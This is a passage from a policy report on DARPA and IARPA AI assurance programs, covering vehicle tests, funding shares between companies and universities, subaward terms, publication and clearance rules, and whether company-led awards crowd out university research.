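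Run-time assurance is the most likely way to certify neural network controllers in the near term, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The paper cites two existing systems that use the same principle, one to stop aircraft hitting the ground and the other to stop them hitting each other, though neither contains machine learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, discuss revisions to an industry standard for run-time assurance in drones. One aim of the standard is to let manufacturers update a complex component without having the whole vehicle recertified.

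### Tests on real vehicles

At the end of the first phase, the teams tried their assurance methods on Boeing's small test aircraft. While the aircraft was taxiing, the software detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA gives neither the number of runs nor a failure rate, so the tests show that the methods can work on an aircraft but not how reliably.

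The other two vehicles provided similar evidence. HRL's software on the ground vehicle separated laser measurements of the ground from all others so the vehicle could find obstacles. DARPA reports that the software significantly outperformed a baseline system and that HRL had verified some of its mathematical properties. The undersea vehicle finished its mission using much less time and energy, which is evidence of better performance more than of safety. Program manager Sandeep Neema said the technologies needed important further work before deployment.

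In the second phase, Boeing and Collins moved on to avoiding collisions in the air. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe a network that steers an aircraft around another and back to its route. They trained it by trial and error in a simple two-dimensional simulator, for the equivalent of three years of flying. They limited the simulated aircraft to turns of 3 degrees per second, although the real one can manage 5, so that the real aircraft could fly any route the network planned.

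Connecting the network directly to the flight controls made the aircraft's movements unstable. The team solved this by having the network plan waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for the existing controller to follow. This also lets people inspect a route before the aircraft flies it. The researchers describe the integration work as enormous, and part of it depended on a detailed simulator that belongs to Boeing. A university group without a partner would find such work hard to do.

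In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most failures, the two aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. But the network had perfect information about the other aircraft, which never reacted or left its planned path. The researchers considered the failure rate too high for the network to operate without a monitor. They demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna Caravan at an airport near Moses Lake, Washington, in 2021, but left the flight data for a separate paper.

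Boeing has continued to work on automated taxiing, and in 2025 it tested a system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board. Boeing (2025) says that a test on a commercial jetliner may follow. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the tests were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on what regulators should require of AI in aircraft. An August conference agenda published by EASA (2025) lists Dragos Margineantu, who had worked on both TaxiNet and the collision avoidance network, among the people presenting the project. Some experience from the DARPA program has evidently stayed at Boeing, though the newer system may contain nothing the program produced.

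Universities need a partner with an aircraft, but it does not have to be a defense prime, because researchers can also get access through the government. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes a formal hazard analysis that an Air Force test squadron and MIT carried out on the XQ-58A, a large drone, before learned agents first flew it in July 2023. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports using control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. These functions are mathematical limits that change a pilot's or computer's commands when the aircraft would otherwise leave a set of safe states.

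### ANSR

A later DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), tries to make AI systems easier to assure by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules and concepts that people and software can check.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins as the teams working on assurance, which meant gathering evidence that a system is correct and estimating the risks of a particular mission. All four also developed algorithms, as did UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Central Florida and Monash University. JHU APL was the evaluator. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* puts the institute's funding at $5.4 million.

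DARPA chose Systems & Technology Research (STR), a research company, to develop use cases. STR and Microsoft built STR's *HAMERITT*, a simulator that generates large numbers of randomized drone missions for training and testing, so the algorithm teams could start without a vehicle. The program was due to end with a live exercise in which an autonomous system would carry out a surveillance mission by itself. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*, the mission was to build a picture of a dense urban area.

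The program was probably close to finishing by July 2025. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) attributes a fall in the program's fiscal year 2026 budget to its approaching end and to a move to another budget line. As of early December 2026, neither JHU APL's measurements nor an account of the live exercise seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the combined systems were easier to assure than ordinary neural networks.

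ANSR has at least contributed to public research by helping to fund work on *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), which compares programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. One such property is that no small change to a particular input can change the network's answer.

### Lockheed Martin's record

Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets and owns the helicopter maker Sikorsky, but public records clearly establish only one AI assurance award to the company, the SABER contract, which began in February 2026.

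Lockheed does not appear in Neema's list of Assured Autonomy performers or among the ANSR teams that DARPA announced. It led none of the eleven XAI teams and was not one of TrojAI's four prime contractors. DARPA (2020) chose five organizations, including Boeing but not Lockheed, to develop algorithms for autonomous dogfights, though that program was about autonomy rather than assurance. Lockheed may have had subawards or classified contracts that these lists leave out.

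*Integrating Neuro-Symbolic Approaches in Autonomous Systems* (Speranzon 2025) presents related research by Lockheed's Advanced Technology Laboratories with MIT and Arizona State University. In one example, drones have found a group of people in distress, but the preconditions are not met for any action available to the planning software. The subject is close to ANSR's, but that is not evidence of an ANSR award.

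### Sikorsky's autonomous Black Hawk

Lockheed has a much more visible record in autonomy. In March, DARPA (2026) announced that the Army had received an experimental Black Hawk helicopter equipped with MATRIX, Sikorsky's autonomy software. MATRIX is the core of ALIAS, a DARPA program to develop automation for existing aircraft.

MATRIX is an autonomy product because it flies the helicopter. An assurance product would give the Army evidence about how safely MATRIX flies, and could in principle work with another company's software. The two categories overlap, since Sikorsky and DARPA had to test MATRIX to develop it, and those tests also provide evidence about its safety.

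The main public evidence is a 2022 flight, the first by a Black Hawk with nobody on board. The software handled the whole mission, from preflight checks to landing, and responded to simulated failures. NASA, Sikorsky and DARPA also used two helicopters in October 2023 to test a system for detecting and avoiding other aircraft. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports that both helicopters had crews.

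In its announcement, DARPA does not say how many flights MATRIX has made, which failures the testers simulated or how often the software responded wrongly, and it does not mention an assurance case or an independent evaluation. The Army may have such evidence privately. It has taken the helicopter for further testing, and its development command will use it as a flying laboratory, so the delivery does not mean the Army has approved MATRIX for routine flights.

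Sikorsky had an advantage over Berkeley and Collins because it makes both the software and the helicopter and did not need another company's permission to connect them. But it may also have solved a different problem. DARPA describes MATRIX as automation and does not mention machine learning. If conventional software does most of the flying, engineers can trace the code to its requirements in the usual way, and the flights provide little evidence about how to assure a network like TaxiNet.

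## How money and contract terms reach universities

Universities worked in most of these programs, often under a company that held the government contract. Official statistics show how much DARPA pays companies and universities directly, but not how much the companies pass on to universities or what the universities have to agree to in return.

### DARPA's direct payments

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, surveys federal agencies every year about their research spending. According to NCSES's *Preliminary Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation*, DARPA committed $4,404 million in fiscal year 2025. Of this, $3,051 million (69%) went to businesses, $719 million (16%) to higher education and $162 million (4%) to nonprofits. Nearly all the rest went to federal agencies and federally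 funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

Universities get a larger share of research money than of development money:

| Type of work | Total, $ million | Businesses | Higher education | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 398 | 45% | 35% | 12% |
| Applied research | 1,703 | 62% | 20% | 4% |
| Advanced technology development | 2,121 | 80% | 11% | 2% |
| Major systems development | 182 | 62% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

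Basic research is done to gain knowledge without a particular use in mind, while applied research has a practical aim. Advanced technology development, which includes building prototypes and testing them in the field, receives almost half of DARPA's money, and this lowers universities' overall share. For GARD, which DARPA called basic research, the 35% figure is a better guide than the 16%.

The 2025 figures are estimates. NCSES's *Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation* gives almost identical percentages in its final figures for 2024. But the amounts for advanced technology development are the same in both years, at $234 million for universities and $43 million for nonprofits. DARPA probably based its 2025 estimates on how it had divided the money in 2024, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that the shares are stable.

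Depending on the comparison, DARPA may or may not favor companies more than the rest of the Department of Defense does. In 2025, universities received 20% of DARPA's applied research money and 17% of the whole department's. But the department spends 40% of its applied research money inside the government, and DARPA has no laboratories of its own. With federal agencies and FFRDCs excluded, universities received 23% of DARPA's applied research money and 33% of the department's.

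### What the totals leave out

Subawards are the biggest gap. NSF instructs defense agencies to report whichever organization they pay first, "even if funds were later passed on to subgrantees or subcontractors". But according to NCSES's *Survey of Federal Funds for Research and Development*, agencies must report the "ultimate performer", and some don't always track their money that far. NCSES has not determined how large the resulting errors are. DARPA presumably followed the instructions for defense agencies, so whatever BBN passed to its university partners in XAI would have counted as money for a business.

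A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let H be the share that universities receive directly, B the share that businesses receive, and s the fraction of their money that businesses pass to universities. The universities' full share is then

H + sB.

If businesses passed on 15% of their funding, universities would receive another $458 million. The universities' share would rise from 16% to about 27%, and the businesses' share would fall from 69% to 59%. The universities' share would be 20% if businesses passed on 5%, and 37% if they passed on 30%. The two groups would have equal amounts if businesses passed on about 38%.

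The 15% is an assumption, and no official figure appears to be public. The true fraction may well be higher in AI assurance than in DARPA's work as a whole, since universities supplied most of the people on TrojAI's teams, though the headcount doesn't show how the money was divided. Universities also pass money to companies when they lead teams that include them, as Berkeley did with Kitware in XAI. If universities passed 10% of their direct awards to companies, their share would fall by 1.6 percentage points.

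"Higher education" also includes university-affiliated research centers such as JHU APL. NSF asks defense agencies how much each center receives, but the published breakdown for DARPA does not separate the centers from other university recipients. If they received a third of the $719 million, ordinary university departments would have received only 11% of DARPA's money directly. FFRDCs have their own category, so money for the SEI does not count as money for Carnegie Mellon.

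The category for businesses is just as mixed. It puts a small research company like Charles River Analytics together with Lockheed Martin.

The survey has no category for AI. The closest is computer and information sciences, though some AI work on vehicles may count as engineering. Agencies also include classified research in their totals, so if universities do little of it, their share of DARPA's open research is higher than these figures suggest.

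### From bid to subaward

A company that wanted to lead a GARD team and have a university develop one of the team's defenses first had to agree with the university on its tasks. DARPA required the lead bidder to describe each task, name the organization responsible for it, set a measurable milestone, and list what the government would receive, such as software or reports. The bidder also had to mark any university task that it believed to be fundamental research, a label that later affects publication.

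The university also has to work out its costs. DARPA did not accept rough estimates for subcontractors, and a missing cost proposal could disqualify the whole bid. A university that did not want to show the company its detailed rates could send them straight to DARPA. Bidders filled in a spreadsheet with separate columns for the lead organization's hours and the subcontractors' hours, so DARPA knows how each team planned to divide the work. The public statistics do not include this information.

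If the bid wins, DARPA signs an agreement with the company, and the company signs one with the university. The university's researchers may have written their own tasks, but once the agreements are signed, they normally need the company's consent to change them. The company has to satisfy DARPA, which reviewed GARD's teams twice a year.

The type of agreement affects how much control the government has. GARD bidders could ask for a grant or a contract, among other options. Under a grant, as NSF defines it, an agency supports a purpose without expecting to be closely involved, while under a contract the agency specifies what it wants and gains rights to the results. For SABER, DARPA offered only contracts and "other transactions", which are more flexible agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules.

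DARPA told SABER bidders that a subcontractor could appear in several bids but could work under only one winning bidder, so universities seeking subcontracts had to choose their partners carefully.

### Overhead at each level

Research projects have direct costs, such as a student's salary or a trip to a test site, and indirect costs, or overhead, for things that many projects share, such as buildings and administration. Universities negotiate their overhead rates with the government. GARD bidders had to state the overhead rates of every organization on the team, because the company and the university each charge their own.

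The following example shows how the charges build up. It assumes that the university's overhead rate is 55%, and that the company adds 5% for managing the subaward and then a 9% fee on the total. The fee is within the range that DARPA considered reasonable for SABER, but the other two rates are invented.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct costs of the university's research | $100,000 |
| University overhead | $55,000 |
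| Company's charge for managing the subaward | $7,750 |
| Company's fee | $14,648 |
| Total cost to DARPA | $177,398 |

The university receives 87% of what DARPA pays, and 56% covers the direct costs of the research. Paying the university directly would cost DARPA $155,000, but DARPA would then have to manage the award and make sure the university's software worked with everyone else's. Whether the company is worth the extra $22,000 or so depends on whether it does this well or mostly forwards reports.

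### The attempt to cap overhead

In 2025, the Department of Defense tried to limit universities' overhead to 15%. If that cap had applied to the subaward in the example, the university would have received $15,000 for overhead instead of $55,000. It would have had to find the other $40,000 elsewhere or do less research.

Jenner & Block, the law firm that represented the universities that challenged the policy, says the policy threatened about $9 billion a year in research funding. This seems to be the total funding affected, since overhead alone could hardly be that large. It is also well above the $5.5 billion the department committed directly to higher education in fiscal 2024. The lawyers may have included subawards, which would be another sign that the direct figures leave out much of the money that reaches universities.

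Judge Brian Murphy heard the case in Boston. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2025), he noted that this was the government's fourth such policy and that judges in his district had blocked or struck down the other three. In October 2025 he set the cap aside, criticizing the department's "obtuseness to the obvious effects of this policy", as Bloomberg Law's *Research Universities Defeat DoD Cap on Research Cost Rates* (2025) reports.

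The case went to a federal appeals court, the First Circuit, in December 2025. By January 2026 the same court had ruled against a similar cap at the National Institutes of Health, according to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026) reports the latest known development, in August, when Murphy ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 of the Association of American Universities' legal fees. Courts usually award such fees only when a case is over, so the appeal in the defense case may have ended, but its outcome is unclear.

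Universities can still charge their negotiated rates on defense awards unless a higher court has restored the cap. A limit could also return through the general rules for federal awards. In January, the law firm Venable expected the White House budget office to address departures from negotiated rates when it revised those rules.

### Permission to publish

A university's freedom to publish depends largely on whether its work counts as fundamental research. GARD's call for proposals uses the definition in a presidential directive, which covers basic and applied research "the results of which ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The directive contrasts this with proprietary research and with the design and production of products. Applied work can therefore qualify, even when the military pays for it.

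For fundamental research in GARD, DARPA did "not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind". It also exempted this research from the Defense Department's rules for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, which require specific computer security measures. If the work stopped being fundamental, those rules would apply.

GARD's terms also allowed teams in which the company's work was restricted but "a subawardee may be conducting fundamental research". The company had to explain in its bid why the university's part qualified as fundamental research. This protects academic researchers but makes them depend on how well the company argues their case. A company could also ask to check papers for its own trade secrets. Subaward agreements are rarely public, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company did this.

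SABER's contractors, by contrast, need permission to publish "any information or results relative to the program". DARPA said that fundamental research probably could not meet the program's goals, or that the work was likely to reveal how military systems perform. A bidder asked whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without these restrictions. DARPA answered that "any potential publication will require pre-publication review and approval", and elsewhere required approval before a paper goes to a journal or conference.

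These terms are especially risky for doctoral students, who need publishable work to finish a thesis and find a job. A student could work on a general method under another grant and use only the restricted version in SABER, but keeping the two apart might be hard.

### Foreign researchers

Export-control laws restrict sharing certain technology with foreigners, even on an American campus. Research that scientists are free to publish is generally exempt. Restricting publication can therefore limit who may work in the laboratory.

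Foreigners could work on GARD if they followed export-control and security rules, but SABER's ban on foreign organizations also covers individuals. DARPA told SABER bidders that foreign professors and students could work under a university subaward only if they were "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents but not people on ordinary student visas. Even permanent residents are not allowed to see SABER's classified or controlled information, and a university that employs them needs a plan to keep it from them. The principal investigator named in a bid should be a citizen with a security clearance.

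University machine learning groups often include many foreign students. These rules could matter more to such a group than the size of the award, because a professor might have to recruit new people before starting work.

### Rights to data and software

The government acquires a right to use software that a performer develops with government money, but does not own it. The performer may also use the software commercially unless export controls or classification prevent this. The two most relevant forms of the government's right are "unlimited rights", which let it use the software for any purpose and give it to anyone, and "government purpose rights", which let it use the software and share it with other contractors only for government work.

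For GARD, DARPA wanted at least government purpose rights. A bidder seeking a contract had to list any software it would deliver with restrictions. If it listed none, the government would assume it had unlimited rights to the software unless someone showed that other money had helped pay for it. Government purpose rights based on such shared funding would normally become unlimited rights after five years.

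Suppose a university uses GARD funds to build a new defense on top of an image-processing program it wrote earlier with a company's money. It can claim restrictions on the old program but should expect the government to have broad rights to the new defense. DARPA also asked any team that relied on proprietary software how the government could use the results and whether there was a nonproprietary alternative.

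In both programs, DARPA considered whether a bidder's intellectual property claims would make it harder to pass the results to users. A university that insisted on tight control of its software could therefore weaken the whole team's bid, which gives the company a reason to press the university for looser terms.

GARD encouraged open-source software, and DARPA expected the testbed to be "made available as open source". This suits most academic groups, because other researchers can then use and cite their work. But in SABER, DARPA promised "full sharing within the AI red team", which includes the government's testers. A university's method could spread quickly among the program's contractors without other academics knowing about it.

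### Security clearances

The clearance rules made it much easier for most universities to join SABER under a company than to lead a team. DARPA required at least three key managers who were American citizens with Secret clearances, along with enough cleared technical staff. Within 90 days of the award, the team also needed enough sites approved for handling Secret material. DARPA's answers to bidders were stricter, requiring the prime contractor to be able to store Secret data before the award. A university without an approved site could rely on its partner's.

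Researchers without clearances can still do some of the work. DARPA expected contractors to be able to do "a good amount" of research in unclassified settings between the field experiments, as long as it followed the program's classification guide. But uncleared researchers cannot attend the experiments, so they have to rely on cleared colleagues to tell them how their methods performed, and those colleagues may not be free to share everything they saw.

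Academics with security clearances would still find it hard to combine teaching with attending all eight of DARPA's experiments. Each lasts seven days, and DARPA wants people who can help to stay for the whole time. Four are due to take place around Seattle and four at West Point, New York. Attending all of them would mean 56 days in the field over about a year and a half.

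## Whether company-led awards crowd out university research

All three known SABER contracts went to companies, and few universities could have met the program's security rules as lead bidders. These awards did not necessarily crowd out university research, because a company can win one without taking anything from a university.

Company-led awards crowd out university research if they cause universities to do less AI assurance research than they would if companies did not get the awards. The size of the effect is the difference between those two amounts. Nobody can observe how much research universities would have done, and it cannot be inferred from the companies' share of the money. Companies that get 80% of a program's budget have crowded out nobody if no university wanted the work, while a company with 10% may have taken the one award that would have kept a university group together.

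Universities can lose three things:

- **Awards.** A university fails to get money that it would have won if companies had not been bidding.
- **Influence over the research agenda.** Academics still have funding, but companies or officials with company backgrounds choose more of the questions.
- **Staff.** Contractors hire researchers or students who would have stayed in universities.

A company-led award can fund university research while reducing the university's control over it. Purdue's researchers had funding and good results in the TrojAI program, but Peraton held the contract and may have had more say over their tasks.

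### The argument in four premises

The case that companies crowd out universities, to the public's cost, needs four premises:

1. The budget is fixed.
2. Companies win awards that universities would otherwise have won.
3. Subawards do not make up the loss.
4. The lost work would have been better or more useful than what the companies did.

With a fixed budget, a simple formula gives the universities' loss. Let C be the money that goes to company-led teams, and q the fraction of it that university-led teams would otherwise have won. Companies pass a fraction s of their awards to universities, and university leads pass a fraction r of theirs to companies. On the displaced awards, worth qC, universities receive s but would have kept 1 − r. Their loss is therefore

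qC(1 − r − s).

Suppose companies lead $10 million of work, and universities would otherwise have won 40% of it. Suppose also that companies pass 30% of their funding to universities, while universities would have passed 10% of theirs to companies. Universities then lose $4 million × (1 − 0.3 − 0.1), or $2.4 million. If companies passed on 60% instead, the loss would be $1.2 million. These fractions are invented, and the 40% is the hardest to estimate because it depends on who would have won the work otherwise.

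### Whether the budget is fixed

Once DARPA has set a program's budget, a dollar for one team is roughly a dollar less for the others. The assumption of a fixed budget is less secure over longer periods, but it fits DARPA's computer science funding in the early 2000s well. According to the Computing Research Association (CRA), that funding averaged $578 million a year over 13 years, adjusted for inflation. Between 2001 and 2004 it rose slightly, from $546 million to $583 million, while university funding fell from $214 million to $123 million. The universities' share dropped from 39% to 21%, and funding for everyone else rose by $128 million.

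*DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005) lists the reasons DARPA gave the Senate for the drop in its university funding. One was greater reliance on corporate research, as the crowding-out argument predicts. But DARPA also cited a need for more classified projects after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress's decision to end controversial projects such as Total Information Awareness over privacy. Universities could have lost money for those reasons even if no company had wanted it. The House Science Committee (2005) held a hearing on the wider shift in federal computer science funding away from basic research.

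Universities can turn to other agencies, but the National Science Foundation was at best a partial substitute for DARPA. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reports that the foundation's funding for university computer science doubled between 1999 and 2005, to almost $500 million. *Basic computer science research takes a hit*, a researcher's blog post from the time, says that applications to the foundation tripled, partly because of DARPA's cuts. The post also describes the foundation's budget as roughly constant, which is hard to reconcile with the doubling, but on either account applications grew faster than the money.

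Companies might also increase the budget. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025) points out that DARPA's largest recipients lobby heavily and make large campaign donations. If this lobbying raises DARPA's budget, universities could receive a smaller share but more money than they would without the companies. No one seems to have measured this effect for assurance research. For a single program, it still seems right to assume that the budget is fixed.

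### Who leads the awards

The table counts the organizations that led teams or had a named role in five programs. The XAI row follows Gunning's list of developers, and the TrojAI row follows IARPA's list of prime performers. DARPA's announcements for Assured Autonomy and ANSR name participants but do not always make clear which ones held contracts directly, so some of the organizations counted for those programs may have been subcontractors.

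| Program and work | University | Nonprofit research institute | Specialist research company | Laboratory inside a defense prime | Defense prime | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI, explanation methods | 7 | 1 (SRI) | 1 (Charles River) | 1 (BBN) | 0 | 1 (PARC) |
| TrojAI, detection methods | 0 | 2 (SRI, ICSI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (Arm, a chip firm; Peraton) |
| Assured Autonomy, assurance methods | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Collins) | 2 (HRL, SGT) |
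| ANSR, algorithms and assurance | 6 | 1 (SRI) | 0 | 0 | 1 (Collins) | 0 |
| Assured Autonomy, test vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (Boeing, Northrop Grumman) | 1 (Army center) |
| SABER, attacks for field tests | 0 | 0 | 1 (Kitware) | 0 | 2 (Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems) | 0 |

Universities hold 16 of the 29 places in the four rows on methods and none of the six in the two rows on vehicles and field tests. These counts exclude GARD because Intel is its only developer whose lead role is clear.

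Defense primes show the opposite pattern. They hold two of the 29 places in method research and four of the six places where the work needs a vehicle or a field test. Both method research places are held through Collins, which is part of RTX, and counting BBN would make it three. The difference is large, but it is based on small numbers.

Defense primes play a much larger role in DARPA's funding as a whole than in its assurance research. From 2012 to 2019, according to Ebrahimi and colleagues, the agency's four largest recipients were BBN ($883 million), Lockheed Martin ($723 million), Northrop Grumman ($540 million) and BAE Systems ($488 million). With Boeing, they received 26% of the agency's funds. BBN's figure may include its parent company, Raytheon, which has no separate entry in the list.

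Boeing and Northrop Grumman were in Assured Autonomy because they owned vehicles used in the program. Lockheed and BAE are more likely to be in SABER for their cleared staff and field experience, since SABER's vehicles come from other programs and DARPA hired the two companies to work on attacks. Vehicle tests can also be done without a prime defense contractor, as an Army center supplied the ground vehicle in Assured Autonomy.

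### Whether universities would have won instead

The best evidence would be DARPA's ranking of the losing bids. If the bid just below the cutoff came from a university, a company probably displaced it. SABER's losing bidders are not publicly known, so outsiders can't apply this test.

The kind of work still gives some idea of q. For the test vehicles in Assured Autonomy, q must be close to zero, because Berkeley and Vanderbilt had no comparable aircraft or undersea vehicle to offer. It could be much higher for TrojAI, because Purdue's group did well enough that it could plausibly have led its own team.

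Contractors might reply that academics often prefer to be subcontractors because someone else then handles the reports and accounts. That is quite possible, and a university that chose not to lead has not lost an award. The argument is weaker where the rules prevented a university from leading. Under DARPA's security rules, a university that cannot store Secret material could not have led a SABER team even if Lockheed had never bid.

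### Whether subawards make up the loss

DARPA's direct awards to universities for computer science fell from $207 million in 2002 to $123 million in 2004. When the agency also counted subcontracts and classified work, the total fell from $215 million to $161 million, IEEE Spectrum reports. So universities lost $84 million in direct awards and got back $30 million, or about 36% of the loss, through subcontracts and classified work.

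Subcontracts alone probably replaced less than that, since the $30 million includes classified research. The premise therefore held in the one period with usable figures. It may be less true of AI assurance today, since universities did much of the work on company-led teams.

Even if subawards replaced all the money universities lose when companies win lead awards, universities could still have less influence. A subcontractor has less control over its tasks and meets the agency's program manager as a member of another organization's team.

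### Whether the lost work would have been better

Universities produce less open research when they lose federal funding. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) followed about 18,000 people who worked on grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They compared researchers whose narrow field had a temporary federal funding cut of at least 40% with researchers whose field never had such a cut. The two groups' results had followed similar trends before the cuts.

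After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. Researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average level. Patenting went up, but the extra patents were less cited and more often belonged to private firms. Private money replaced some of what researchers had lost, so their total funding fell by only 14%.

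DARPA cut its funding for university computer science by 43% from 2001 to 2004, which would have been large enough to count in the study if DARPA had been the field's only federal source. But the study's publications come from PubMed, which mostly indexes medical research, and the cuts it examines came from congressional budget decisions. The study is good evidence that universities suffer when they lose federal awards. It does not show that companies cause the loss, or that they would have done worse work with the money.

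The assurance programs themselves provide only weak comparisons between company-led and university-led research. In XAI, the two kinds of team had similar published results. In TrojAI, university detectors often outranked the contractors', but ICSI and SRI also did some of the program's best work, and an award to another university might not have produced anything as useful.

The premise is more convincing for defense primes than for research contractors. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) finds that the quality of the leading defense contractors' innovation has declined relative to the private sector in recent decades, even as their profits and assets grew. But those companies hold few of the awards for assurance methods that universities might have won. SRI and BBN compete with universities much more closely, and the decline among the primes provides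 little evidence about them.

### Open and conventional solicitations

Howell and colleagues' main study is of an Air Force program that gives research awards to small firms. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology the Air Force might need.

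The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms just above the cutoff for an award with firms just below it. These firms should be much alike, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is probably an effect of winning. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms win more often. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available money determined the cutoff. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won one of these awards before.

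In simplified form, with controls for a firm's rank and competition left out, the model is

Y = β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open.

Y is an outcome, such as whether the firm later won a Defense Department contract outside the small-business program. Award is 1 for winners, and Open is 1 in open competitions. The effect of winning is β₁ for a conventional award and β₁ + β₂ for an open one. For later defense contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and β₂ was 20.0, so an open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 points. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by about 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points, even though a first-stage open award was worth only about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for a conventional one.

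Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these. They seemed to increase a firm's chance of winning another award from the same small-business program, by about three times the average rate. That result was only weakly significant, and the effect was smaller when the researchers included all proposals since 2003. The result still fits a common complaint that some firms depend on these awards without selling much to the military or anyone else.

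Open competitions attracted younger firms, but this does not fully explain the difference between open and conventional competitions. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning the open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by 15.1 percentage points. Winners of less specific conventional competitions also did better on patents than winners of more specific ones.

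All the applicants were small firms, so the study does not show what would have happened if universities had won. Its lesson for AI assurance concerns how agencies write calls for proposals. GARD set numerical targets but left the method to the bidders, which puts it somewhere between the two Air Force models. If narrow specifications hold back new ideas, giving a university the same narrow contract may not help much. The study's outcome measures also suit AI assurance poorly, since a good test of a neural network may lead to a paper and free software instead of a patent or a large contract.

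Assurance research has repeat winners, but they are not all companies. SRI worked on XAI, TrojAI and ANSR, and Berkeley worked on XAI, Assured Autonomy and ANSR. The Air Force wanted its small awards to lead firms to other contracts, whereas a research laboratory may keep winning because it keeps doing good research.

### Program managers and the organizations they know

Companies could influence the research agenda through the people who run DARPA's programs. In a preliminary paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues use DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019 to examine whether these managers favor organizations where they once worked or studied. Of the projects in the paper, 75% had managers with industry experience and 51% had managers with academic research experience; some managers had both.

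An organization counts as "connected" once it receives money from a manager who used to work there. Kitware, for example, became connected in 2018, when a former employee was managing one of its projects. Connected organizations received 28% more money per project per year than others did. Accounting for earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding left the difference about the same.

Managers may be showing favoritism toward organizations they are connected to, or they may know which organizations are good at a particular kind of work. Ebrahimi and colleagues prefer the second explanation because connected organizations went on to produce more patents and citations. Projects already underway when an organization gained a connection through another project did no better than average, which suggests that the advantage comes from matching organizations to the right projects. The link between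 connections and patents was strongest for managers with industry experience and for privately held companies.

The evidence is correlational, and something the researchers did not measure could explain both the funding and the patents. Their definition of a connection also makes the result harder to interpret, because an organization still counts as connected on later projects even if it has no tie to the new manager. Universities can be connected too. The study therefore supports the idea that personal knowledge affects who gets DARPA's money, but it does not show that this moves money from universities to companies. A better test would be whether the universities' share of similar programs falls when a manager from industry replaces one from a university.

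Patents are again a weak measure for assurance research. DARPA's managers can choose universities for most of a program's lead awards, as they did for XAI.

### Private research spending and staff

Economists also use "crowding out" to mean government research money replacing money that companies would have spent themselves. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French firms. Governments may fund industries that were about to grow anyway, which could make a simple correlation misleading, so the researchers used predicted changes in defense research spending, which should depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects.

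One study found that public money increases private research spending, an effect economists call crowding in. A government contract may therefore lead a company like Intel to spend more of its own money on robustness. The study does not show whether universities do less research as a result, and it covers a much broader range of industries than AI assurance.

Crowding in could make universities' staffing problems worse. If a contract leads a company to expand its research, it needs more researchers, and some likely candidates work in universities. With few qualified people available, part of the extra money may just raise salaries. There appears to be no direct evidence on staff in the assurance programs. Following the careers of students who worked on XAI and TrojAI would be a good start, though commercial AI companies have probably hired more of them than defense contractors have.

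### A program for universities alone

Purdue, Indiana, Stony Brook and UC San Diego might each have led a TrojAI team if IARPA had reserved all of the program's lead awards for universities and kept the budget and NIST's tests the same.

Suppose the awards totaled $20 million and companies passed half of that to universities. If universities had led the awards instead and passed 5% to companies, they would have received another $9 million under the formula (with q equal to 1). They could have hired more students and dealt with IARPA directly. They would not have gained much freedom to take part in public research, since TrojAI's tests were already open to anyone. They could probably have managed the engineering, because university groups were already submitting working detectors.

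The $9 million would have come from Arm, ICSI, Peraton and SRI, which did research of their own. Universities would have crowded out contractors, and the program might have lost SRI's success with navigation agents and ICSI's ten-minute scans. A less varied set of teams might also have produced detectors that were less useful in combination, unless other universities brought equally different ideas. On balance, a university-only TrojAI would probably have done about as well, and better if Purdue's group lacked people more than ideas.

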